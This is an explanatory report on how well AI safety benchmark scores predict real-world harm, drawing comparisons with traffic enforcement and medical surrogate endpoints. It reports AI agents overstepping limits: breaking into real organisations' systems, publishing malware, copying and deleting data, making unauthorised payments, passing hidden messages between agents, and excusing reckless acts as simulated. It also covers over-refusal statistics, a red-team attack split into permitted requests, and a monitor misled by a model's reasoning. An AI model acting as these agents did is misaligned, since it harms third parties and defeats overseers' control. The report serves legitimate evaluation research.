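| Scorer | What it counts as unsafe | Share of answers rated unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Any answer to the question | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | A specific and convincing answer, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 45% |
| HarmEval | An answer that raises an ethical concern | 35% |
| HEx-PHI | At least 4 out of 5 for helping to violate a policy | 29% |
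| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | 12% |

The 97% is an extreme case. That scorer uses a small, old model as its judge and rated almost everything unsafe, whichever prompts it graded. Without it, the highest rate is still nearly four times the lowest. Stop sign compliance rates have the same problem, since the share of drivers who "stopped" depends on whether observers count a car rolling at 3 mph.

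Across all the benchmarks, a model's unsafe rate typically varied more when the scorer changed than when the prompts changed (the median standard deviations were 15.5 and 9.9 percentage points, respectively). But the scorer mattered more for only eight of the 13 models, so this is weak evidence that scorers generally matter more than prompts.

Scorers disagreed most about borderline answers. If a user asks how surveillance cameras can reveal private information, for example, some scorers penalise any substantial explanation, while others penalise only usable instructions. Style can also affect judgments. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite research in which starting a response with an apology shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%.

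A customer choosing between models may care only about how they rank, and the rankings were fairly stable at the top and bottom. Google's Gemma 2 was always among the three safest models, and two models altered to suppress refusals were always among the four least safe. In the middle, the rankings depended much more on the test, and one model fine-tuned for finance moved across nine of the 13 positions.

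### Do benchmarks agree about a kind of harm?

Two benchmarks may both produce a privacy score without measuring the same thing. Construct validity is how well a test measures what its makers say it measures. Khan and Hadfield-Menell checked this with a method that the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske published in 1959.

The method compares two correlations. The first is between different benchmarks' rankings of the models on the same harm, such as privacy. The second is between one benchmark's rankings of the models on different harms, such as privacy and fraud. If the benchmarks measure privacy, the first correlation should be higher. If the second is higher, a model's privacy rank depends more on the choice of benchmark than on anything specific to privacy.

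| Harm category | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Adult content | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Malware | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Political campaigning | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Privacy | 0.29 | 0.69 |

Only four of the ten categories passed: fraud, adult content, physical harm and economic harm. Their margins were at most 0.03, and three were below 0.01, too small to mean much with 13 models. Malware and illegal activity failed by similarly small margins.

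A narrow failure doesn't necessarily mean the benchmark is flawed either. A model altered to stop refusing will probably help with both malware and fraud, so it should rank similarly on different harms.

More importantly, the benchmarks agreed well in six categories, with correlations of about 0.8, but poorly in the last three in the table. A claim that one model protects privacy better than another therefore needs support from more than one benchmark. Part of the disagreement may come from the prompts, since Khan and Hadfield-Menell matched categories by name and "privacy" can refer to different things in two benchmarks.

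### One score for several behaviours

HELM Safety, a Stanford University leaderboard, averages five benchmarks into one score. Four of them concern harmful requests. On three of those four, the average model passes 92% to 94% of the items, which leaves little room to tell models apart. The fourth, HarmBench, has an average pass rate of 67% and still separates models well.

Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, tested whether HarmBench measures one underlying tendency to refuse harmful requests. They had results for 81 models on 398 items. Their method, item response theory, also helps examiners to analyse exam questions. In its simpler form, the probability that a model passes an item is

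1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's tendency to refuse, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates models. A model whose θ equals b has a 50% chance of passing. If HarmBench measures one attribute, a single θ for each model should be enough to predict its results.

Stewart and colleagues compared this with a version that gives each model three values of θ, one for each type of item:

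- direct harmful requests (199 items)
- harmful requests within a longer scenario (99 items)
- requests to reproduce copyrighted text (100 items)

They repeatedly held out a fifth of the results and predicted those results from the rest. The typical probability that a version gave to the actual result, calculated from their error measure, log-loss, was about 72% for the best version with one attribute and 77% for the version with three. The version with three attributes did better in every test.

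The copyright items differed most from the others. Whether a model reproduces a song's lyrics depends largely on whether it memorised them in training. A model that never memorised the lyrics can pass without identifying the request as a problem.

When Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright items, separating direct requests from longer scenarios still raised the typical probability, but only from about 75% to 76%. Without those items, HarmBench might therefore be close enough to a single measure for many purposes.

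The mixture of items matters because models that fail in different ways can get the same score. Suppose one model refuses all 298 dangerous requests but reproduces copyrighted text on all 100 copyright items, while another passes every copyright item but helps with 100 of the dangerous requests. Both pass 298 of the 398 items and score 75%.

Stewart and colleagues also compared OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same estimated tendency to refuse. If only that tendency mattered, the developer should not affect how a model does on a particular item, but it did on 13 items. When they matched models separately on each of the three types of request, only one such item remained. This would be expected if the overall score mixes several attributes, but the narrower matching could also hide real differences between the developers. The comparison included only 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models.

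### Refusing too much and too little

A model can score perfectly on harmful requests by refusing everything, so testers also need to measure over-refusal. Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both in 21 open models, most of them small and fairly old. These are some of the results on OR-Bench, a benchmark that includes harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones:

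| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.5% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Airavata refused two in five harmless requests and still answered more than one in ten harmful ones unsafely. Across the 21 models, the correlation between these two failure rates was −0.03. With so few models, a moderate correlation is still possible (the plausible range is about −0.46 to 0.41), but a refusal rate alone is a poor guide to whether a model answers harmful requests unsafely.

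Making a given model stricter can still make it refuse more harmless requests. The system prompt in Anthropic's app reduced harmful answers from all four models in the earlier table but also increased over-refusal in all four. Comparing different models can hide this trade-off because some are better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. Traffic researchers face the same problem when they compare different drivers instead of the same driver at different times.

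A model can also over-refuse mainly on particular subjects. In another benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B refused 16% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. A related model refused to respond to a user who wrote about being proud to be Jewish.

The result also depends on the choice of prompts. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite a finding that one model's refusal rate ranged from 13% to 58% across over-refusal benchmarks.

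Safeguards outside the model can make an even larger difference. The system card reports that Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless requests on its own and 0.59% in the app. But when the model launched in June 2026, Anthropic added safeguards that pass some conversations to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that these safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes catch harmless requests.

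Outside testers had a very different experience. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, which tests AI agents on long tasks. The safeguards flagged science questions as "cybersecurity or biology".

All of these figures could be accurate. Most people rarely ask an AI system about biology or computer security, so safeguards that block many such questions may affect few sessions. But a biologist would learn little from the 0.01%, because it describes the model without the safeguards that do most of the blocking.

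### Scoring the answer instead of the refusal

If testers count only refusals, an answer too vague to help anyone lowers the score as much as a complete set of harmful instructions. StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench avoid this by checking whether the answer contains specific harmful information.

OpenAI applied a similar idea to training when it introduced safe-completions with GPT-5 in August 2025. This method focuses on what the model's answer contains. Before that, OpenAI had mostly trained its models to either help fully or refuse, depending on how harmful the request looked.

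In safe-completions training, OpenAI penalises answers that violate its policy, more heavily for serious violations, and otherwise rewards helpfulness. A model might explain in general terms how an explosive works but leave out the quantities, or decline and suggest a safe alternative. This approach suits questions that both students and attackers might ask. It could lower a model's refusal rate while making its answers less dangerous, and the model would then wrongly appear less safe on a test that counts only refusals.

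Judging an answer's content is harder than spotting a refusal. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 in Anthropic's tests came from questions about illegal drugs. In one case, Fable 5.1 refused to name a dose for an injection but explained how to inject more safely. Many such answers discouraged drug use, but Anthropic still flagged them for their practical detail because it deliberately grades strictly. A drug charity might give the same advice, so whether these answers count as failures depends on the policy's purpose.

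Grading one answer at a time can also miss harm that comes from combining several answers. Before Fable 5.1's release, testers from Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get it to reproduce known software attacks with its cybersecurity safeguards switched on. In ten sessions, they split an attack into defensive or educational requests, each of which the policy allows. Four of those sessions produced a working attack, but only after a weaker model had supplied crucial parts.

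Fable 5.1 could therefore have complied with the policy in every answer and still contributed to an attack. Its contribution may have been small, since Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results.

### Agents that break rules

An AI agent can run code, use websites and take other actions, so testers have to look beyond what it writes. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined four benchmarks of agent safety to see whether one could stand in for another. Three of them had results for the same 18 models:

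- AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task the agent completes.
- InjecAgent checks whether the agent follows malicious instructions that an attacker has planted in its data.
- R-Judge shows the model records of what other agents did and asks whether each was safe.

The rankings were very different. In these selected results, higher scores indicate greater safety, and the R-Judge figure is the share of harmless records that the model correctly called harmless.

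| Model | AgentHarm | InjecAgent | R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| o3-mini | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.50 |

Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score of all 18 models and the worst R-Judge figure. Its AgentHarm score may partly reflect limited ability, because an agent that tries to complete a harmful task and fails scores the same as one that refuses.

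These benchmarks test different behaviours, so they can disagree without any of them being wrong. But a company that picked an agent by its "safety score" could end up with a very different agent depending on the benchmark.

A separate flaw in R-Judge's main score is that a program that always answers "unsafe" can outscore models that have some ability to tell safe records from unsafe ones. The score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so 52.7% of the program's warnings would be correct. It would also catch every unsafe record, giving it an F1 score of 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.69. Five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested scored lower, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

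Other tests give agents legitimate tasks and count how often they break the rules. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counts an agent as cheating if it goes outside the permitted scope or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. The institute didn't prompt the models to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then took them anyway, and that Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but treated its own exceptions as acceptable.

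Violations are easier to judge in these tests than in many tests of harmful requests, because a rule such as "don't access this server" leaves less room for interpretation. But testers still have to notice the violation. UK AISI uses a language model to search the records of what each agent did, and it describes its counts as lower bounds because the search can miss cases. NIST, the American standards agency, had people confirm each case of successful cheating that its tool found. It also warns that its figures reflect what the tool detected, not how any model behaves in absolute terms.

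Cheating can become more dangerous even if its rate stays constant. According to The Decoder, UK AISI warns that more capable models could cheat in ways that are harder to detect and do more damage.

### Common requests and serious ones

Most benchmarks give every violation the same weight. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates. Only 36 distinguish between levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled justification for the levels.

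Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model doesn't refuse by how often people make such requests. They illustrate this with refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, and a collection of real chatbot conversations called WildChat. The last column applies their formula:

| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Unrefused requests per million |
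|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | about 1,530 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | about 9,010 |

Yu and colleagues themselves list about 11,500 for violence and 1,200 for sexual content, but those figures don't follow from their formula.

The model refuses requests for sexual content slightly more often than requests about violence, but it lets through about six times as many requests for sexual content because people make them much more often. Adjusting for the number of requests accounts for exposure, which a plain refusal rate leaves out. It doesn't account for severity, and one answer that helps someone plan an attack could do more harm than thousands of explicit stories. The formula also depends on the model refusing real requests as often as those in the benchmark.

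### The case for compliance scores

Despite these problems, developers can use a compliance score to detect a change before anyone gets hurt. Traffic researchers often need years of crash data to evaluate a new rule, but a developer can run thousands of prompts before release at little cost. Anthropic found in testing that Fable 5.1 handled harmful requests less reliably than earlier models, mostly in one policy area. It also found that the app's system prompt corrected most of the problem, and it encourages companies that build on its models to add similar instructions.

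Scores are also reasonably comparable if the prompts, judge and settings stay the same. A developer can rerun an updated test on its older models, as Anthropic does, so that a change in the test doesn't look like a change in behaviour. Comparing scores from two developers' private tests is much riskier. Khan and Hadfield-Menell recommend publishing the judge, rubric and threshold with every score, along with how much the result changes under other scoring methods.

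Tests of closely related behaviour sometimes agree. Wang and colleagues compared AgentHarm with a test of whether models answer forbidden questions when users try to trick them. They found a correlation of 0.72 after adjusting for the models' general knowledge. The uncertainty range is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97, but the result suggests that both tests measure some general willingness to help with harmful requests.

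A usage policy is also a commitment that other people rely on. A school may have chosen a chatbot for its pupils because the developer said it wouldn't discuss methods of self-harm. The school has a legitimate interest in whether that is true, even if nobody can show that fewer children get hurt after the chatbot's release. To check the developer's claim, the test should cover the product that pupils use, including its system prompt and safeguards, in conversations as long as theirs.

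## Do AI systems that comply more cause less harm?

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of AI systems' compliance scores with the harm they caused after release. The closest study compares test results with violations after release, but doesn't measure whether anyone got hurt. The rest of the evidence is indirect. It includes the security incidents that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in 2026 and a trial of how much AI helps beginners with laboratory work.

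### From test scores to violations in real use

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of predicting how often a new ChatGPT model would misbehave. The first tests the new model on prompts that made earlier models fail, as OpenAI does in its system cards. The second has the new model write the next reply in ordinary conversations with the previous model. After release, the team ran the same automated graders on real conversations.

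The hard prompts correctly predicted whether a type of violation would become more or less common 54% of the time, barely better than a coin toss, compared with 92% for the replayed conversations. These figures cover only violations whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. They probably rest on 13 cases (7/13 is 54% and 12/13 is 92%), so the true gap could be much smaller. Hard prompts can reveal rare, serious failures that ordinary conversations would miss, but a better score on them was only a weak sign that violations would fall.

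Replaying conversations has limits too. The predicted rates were mostly within a factor of two to five of the real ones, but the team expected one kind of cheating in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies and later found it in 35.2. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as in the previous model worked about as well overall as replaying conversations.

Outsiders can make similar predictions from the public WildChat conversations, though less precisely. OpenAI found that 95% of predictions made this way were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate.

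In the study by Williams and colleagues, a language model graded the conversations both before and after release, so any violation it tends to overlook would be missing from both counts. Even a perfect forecast of violations would not show how violations relate to harm. Yu and colleagues point out that halving a model's toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm the model does.

### How much difference does a model's help make?

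Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the other means available. It limits how much harm refusals can prevent. If an attacker could find the same information with a search engine, a refusal doesn't prevent any harm.

The largest public trial of AI uplift in a biology laboratory is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. They worked alone on five tasks that together model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence, for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

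The team randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use the internet, but with AI tools blocked. The assessors didn't know which group anyone was in.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

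Neither difference was statistically significant. Only four people with AI and five without it succeeded at the core tasks, so that result is very weak evidence. The team had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. Participants with AI were more likely to reach 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

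If the central estimate is right, AI accounted for about 30% (0.42/1.42) of the successes among people who had it, so refusing every request would have prevented roughly that share at most. The share is 62% at the top of the range, while at the bottom AI made success less likely.

The trial doesn't show that AI is safe to give to someone who wants to build a weapon. Models have improved a lot since mid-2025, and people with more training might benefit more from them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. Even a 1.4-fold increase in the chance of success would matter a great deal for an attack that could kill thousands of people.

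The study does show that written tests can overstate how much a model helps in practice. The models had beaten experts on some biology benchmarks, yet participants who used them more did no better at cell culture, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. A model that answers a dangerous question in a test has violated the policy, but a beginner may not be able to use the answer.

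The trial compared people with and without AI, not people with strict and lenient models. It also ran without the companies' safety classifiers, which filter out dangerous requests. Comparing filtered and unfiltered access would be more informative about compliance, and Anthropic accidentally came close to creating that comparison. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not run for roughly 50,000 contractors from May 2025 to April 2026.

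This resembles Houston's decision to switch off its red-light cameras, but Houston kept counting crashes, whereas the setting that disabled Anthropic's filters also disabled logging. Even complete logs might have provided little evidence about harm, because so few people try to build biological weapons that a group of 50,000 would probably include none.

Developers also study uplift in actual misuse. In a threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and judges how much AI added to the speed, scale and depth of each operation. These cases show that some people use the models to cause harm. But they include only misuse that Anthropic noticed, and estimating the uplift requires guessing what each attacker would have done without AI.

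### When a refused user can go elsewhere

If one model refuses a request, the user can ask another. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a safety benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.89 out of 1 and Mistral Large scored 0.17. Mistral Large would therefore probably answer many requests that Claude Haiku 4.5 refuses. The benchmark doesn't measure how often people switch models, or whether the more permissive model's answers are as useful.

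Suppose 1,000 people ask a model for dangerous help and its developer raises the refusal rate from 90% to 99%. The model now refuses 90 more people. If none of them can get the help elsewhere, all 90 go without it. If nine in ten can get it elsewhere, only nine people go without it, even though the compliance score rises by the same amount.

The control group in the biology trial had no AI, so the trial's result is closest to what would happen if every developer refused. If only one refuses, users can turn to another company's model instead of a search engine, so the refusal prevents less harm. A rule that covers all developers could therefore prevent more harm than the same rule at one company, as long as people can't get an equally capable model without safeguards.

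Refusals prevent the most harm when no other available system can do what the model can. After its models broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI said that many other models, including open-source ones, would soon have comparable abilities. If so, a refusal may only delay an attack, though that still helps if defenders fix the weakness in the meantime.

### Agents that entered real systems

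An agent can cause harm without a malicious user. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which models broke into real organisations' systems. It later found a fourth, and a search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

All four happened in cybersecurity exercises where the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left it open. According to Anthropic's September assessment, the effects and the models' reasoning varied:

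- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to the fictional target's, copied user data and deleted records.
- An internal research model entered an outside system but stopped when it recognised that the system was real.
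- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying to abandon the task.

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic replayed the incident with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model usually continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated the company as part of the exercise.

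None of the prompts listed which systems were off limits. A test of whether the models followed their written instructions could therefore have counted some of this behaviour as compliant.

The three incidents from the first review involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. By that measure, the models behaved acceptably in 99.996% of runs. But probably few of those runs combined open internet access with a task that the model couldn't solve honestly. When Anthropic recreated that situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs.

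The 82% doesn't estimate what would happen in normal use either, because the test used another AI model to try to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic also ran the original exercises without the safeguards that customers get. It found that Claude Fable 5's filters would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which UK AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the live internet, where it took unauthorised actions.

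Some violations did little apparent damage. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes an OpenAI agent that got around a government website's access controls to download 24 years of hospital bed data. Another found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it and made a payment with it. Both agents questioned whether this was acceptable, then went ahead.

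In OpenAI's most serious case, agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to leave each other messages in a shared internal software service, which they also used to reach the internet. In July, while looking for solutions to a cybersecurity test, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

### What earlier scores and violations had shown

Anthropic had little warning about Mythos 5 from its tests before release. The company had trained two versions and released the one its employees found more usable. That version did slightly worse than the other on behavioural tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Its scores were also close to those of an earlier model, Mythos Preview.

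*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the Mythos Preview system card, reports that the model failed one test of destructive actions 0.8% of the time, compared with 25.0% for the older Opus 4.5. Those scores would have been reassuring. After the incidents, Anthropic built a test of whether models explain away evidence that they should stop. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, Mythos Preview averaged about 2.4 and Mythos 5 about 4. Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 had looked alike partly because nobody had tested for this behaviour directly.

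Anthropic had seen milder forms of the problem before. Fable 5 had found excuses to fix prices in a simulated business, for example. But the number of mild violations didn't identify the most dangerous model:

| Model | Training runs with mild rule-bending | Training runs with reckless acts excused as "simulated" | Simulated exercises with severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 2.6% | 0.09% | 21% |
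| Mythos 5 | 2.0% | 0.14% | 82% |
| Opus 5 | 2.7% | 0.21% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 2.5% | 0.02% | 33% |

The training figures come from late in each model's training, and the middle column covers only certain computer tasks. Mythos 5 had the lowest rate of mild rule-bending and by far the highest rate of severe harm. Most of the mild cases involved things like guessing an answer or ignoring an instruction that no test would check, which may have little to do with attacking a company.

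Reckless acts that a model excuses as simulated resemble what went wrong much more closely, but late in training they were more common in Opus 5 than in Mythos 5. Earlier in its training, Mythos 5 had a 0.65% rate of such acts, which might have prompted a closer look. Four models with different training tasks are too few to rule out a relationship.

At OpenAI, minor violations would have been a useful warning. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, agents increasingly searched for hidden files, probed the limits of their tools and sent each other forbidden messages. The company worked this out only afterwards, although one of its teams had seen an agent use the message board and reach the internet in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in.

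These events involved the same hazard as the later attack, much like the earlier overfilled towers at Texas City. They didn't help prevent the attack because the people who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

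Automated monitors can also miss violations that a person would find obvious. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during its incident, apparently because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. When Anthropic gave the monitor the actions and their results without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. The measured compliance rate therefore depended heavily on the monitor's input.

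### Harm from obeying and refusing

Agents caused some of this harm while trying to do what they had been told. OpenAI's cybersecurity test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Agents rarely gave up, and some took greater risks the longer they worked.

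Many agents had already found the correct answer by cheating. They had read online that the test also checked how they had reached the answer, so they kept attacking Hugging Face to pass that check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include. Another agent hesitated to run unauthorised code until a different agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission. An evaluator who scored only persistence and obedience would have rated these agents highly.

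Anthropic now trains models to accept failure when a task is impossible. It left early versions of this training out of the released Mythos 5, partly because weak evidence suggested that the training made the model lazy. The company now considers leaving it out a mistake.

Refusals can also leave people worse off. A person who is going to inject a drug may do it less safely if a model refuses to explain how to lower the risk, and someone in a suicidal crisis may stop looking for help after a curt refusal. These harms are plausible, but none of the studies cited here followed people after a refusal, so we can't estimate how common they are.

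The biology trial gives a rough idea of how much help legitimate users could lose through refusals. Participants with AI succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average. A filter that blocks questions about cell culture would take that benefit away from attackers and also from students, who are far more numerous.

Substitution limits this harm too, because a student can ask another model, just as an attacker can. But an attacker may be more determined to find one, and a person in distress may not try again, so a strict filter could mostly block people it wasn't meant to stop.

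### Where the comparison with traffic breaks down

Much of the traffic evidence also applies to AI systems. AI developers can observe huge numbers of cases, as a roadside camera can. They also write many of their rules in advance, so each case can be checked against them. A user whose request is refused can try another model, much as a driver can take another route to avoid a camera.

Harm from AI systems is much harder to count. When a car injures someone, police often record it in a standard form, and researchers can divide the total by miles driven. AI has no equivalent register. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has documented 44 incidents involving agents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In its list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, METR scores each incident by how far the agent knowingly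 exceeded its task and how much it tried to hide. Researchers can't calculate a rate from the list because nobody knows how many incidents it is missing.

Companies decide much of what becomes public about AI incidents. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that OpenAI chose not to disclose that its agents had taken over a German wiki, where researchers counted more than 15,000 edits. The company considered the case similar to others it had shared. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States wouldn't cover such events.

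Companies may also be unaware of incidents. In October, OpenAI disclosed four incidents from June, three of which it hadn't known about until August or September. A low incident count could therefore mean that a company's models are safe or that the company isn't looking very hard for incidents.

Other sources can't fully make up for this. OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, has an AI-generated summary and classifies the event from a news article. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which covers the Hugging Face attack, draws on six days of work at OpenAI by three outside researchers. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep information such as agents' written reasoning and give it to investigators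 on request, which would at least make individual cases easier to explain.

AI systems also change too quickly for the methods that traffic researchers prefer. Researchers can reasonably compare crashes in the three years before a new speed limit with those in the three years after, because roads and drivers change slowly. The four ChatGPT models that Williams and colleagues studied all came out within about seven months. Violation rates often varied more while one model was in use than they changed when the next model replaced it, perhaps partly because OpenAI updated the models' standing instructions.

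Unlike most drivers, some people who misuse AI deliberately look for cases where the rules fail. If a model fails to refuse 1% of dangerous requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 different wordings has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A 99% compliance rate may therefore offer good protection against a casual user but little against a persistent one.

Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested. The more common concern is that it will then behave better than in real use, as drivers slow down for a visible camera, but it may also behave worse. In Anthropic's simulated exercises, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were fake. Those results could overstate the danger in real use, unless the models also mistake a real system for a fake one, as Mythos 5 appeared to do. Replaying real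 conversations reduces the problem, since models in the OpenAI study suspected a test about as rarely during replays as in actual use.

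## How could a compliance rate be tested as a stand-in for harm?

Medical researchers also replace rare or slow outcomes with ones they can measure sooner. For example, they might test a heart drug by recording blood pressure instead of waiting years to count heart attacks. Some of these substitutes have badly misled doctors, so statisticians have worked out what evidence is needed to justify using one. AI developers could apply the same tests to a policy compliance rate.

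### When one outcome can replace another

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition. A measure counts as a surrogate only if a test of whether a treatment affects the measure is also a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Molenberghs, Alonso and colleagues (2014), in *Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Studies*, list the criteria that Prentice derived from this definition:

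1. The treatment affects the surrogate.
2. The treatment affects the true outcome.
3. The surrogate predicts the true outcome.
4. The surrogate captures the treatment's full effect on the true outcome.

The last criterion is the hardest to meet. In the simplest case, analysts fit the equation

T = μ + βZ + γS

where T is the true outcome, S is the surrogate, and Z is 1 for treated patients and 0 for the rest. If the surrogate captures everything, β is zero, so treated and untreated patients with the same surrogate value do equally well on average. Otherwise, the treatment also affects the outcome by some other route.

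For red-light cameras, the violation rate would fail this test as a surrogate for total crashes, because it doesn't reflect the additional rear-end crashes.

Whether a surrogate works therefore depends on the treatment. Prentice notes that smoking habits might stand in for lung cancer when comparing educational programmes, but not when comparing drugs meant to prevent the disease. Similarly, a policy compliance rate might track harm when a developer trains a model to recognise dangerous requests, but not when the developer trains it to phrase answers in ways the judge approves of.

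Prentice's criteria are hard to apply. A small trial may find no significant β even when β isn't zero. Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin suggested calculating how much of the treatment's effect the surrogate explains. If a treatment prevents 10 deaths per 1,000 patients, and a difference of four remains between treated and untreated patients with equal surrogate values, the surrogate explains 60% of the effect. But this percentage is very unstable when the treatment has a small effect. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for planning trials, describes the criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

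### Correlation across patients and across trials

Molenberghs and colleagues prefer to pool many trials and calculate two correlations. The individual-level correlation shows whether patients with better surrogate values have better outcomes, after adjusting for treatment. The trial-level correlation shows whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more.

To calculate the trial-level correlation, analysts estimate α, the treatment's effect on the surrogate, and β, which now means its total effect on the true outcome, in each trial. They then measure how much of the variation in β across trials α explains. If α explains nearly all of it, the effect on the surrogate in a new trial is a good guide to the effect on the true outcome.

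A strong individual-level correlation doesn't guarantee a strong trial-level one. For example, drivers with more citations have more accidents, but we can't infer from this that a measure that reduces citations will reduce accidents. The speed studies that Elvik and colleagues collected come closer to a trial-level test, because each gives a change in mean speed and a change in crashes.

This method needs many trials. Molenberghs and colleagues applied it to five trials of a schizophrenia drug, using a symptom scale as the surrogate for a doctor's overall judgment of improvement. They warned that a regression on five data points, one per trial, could make the surrogate look better than it is. When they instead grouped patients by the 176 investigators who treated them, the correlation was consistently lower.

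Drug regulators often accept surrogates without this evidence. *Analysis Suggests Additional Evidence Necessary for Surrogate Markers* (Jordan, 2024) describes how a team led by Joshua Wallach reviewed 37 surrogates that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 of them, Wallach's team found no published meta-analysis of how well effects on the surrogate match effects on any clinical outcome.

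### Drugs that improved the surrogate and raised deaths

After a heart attack, people with frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. The FDA approved three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) because they suppressed these heartbeats, and doctors assumed the drugs would also prevent deaths.

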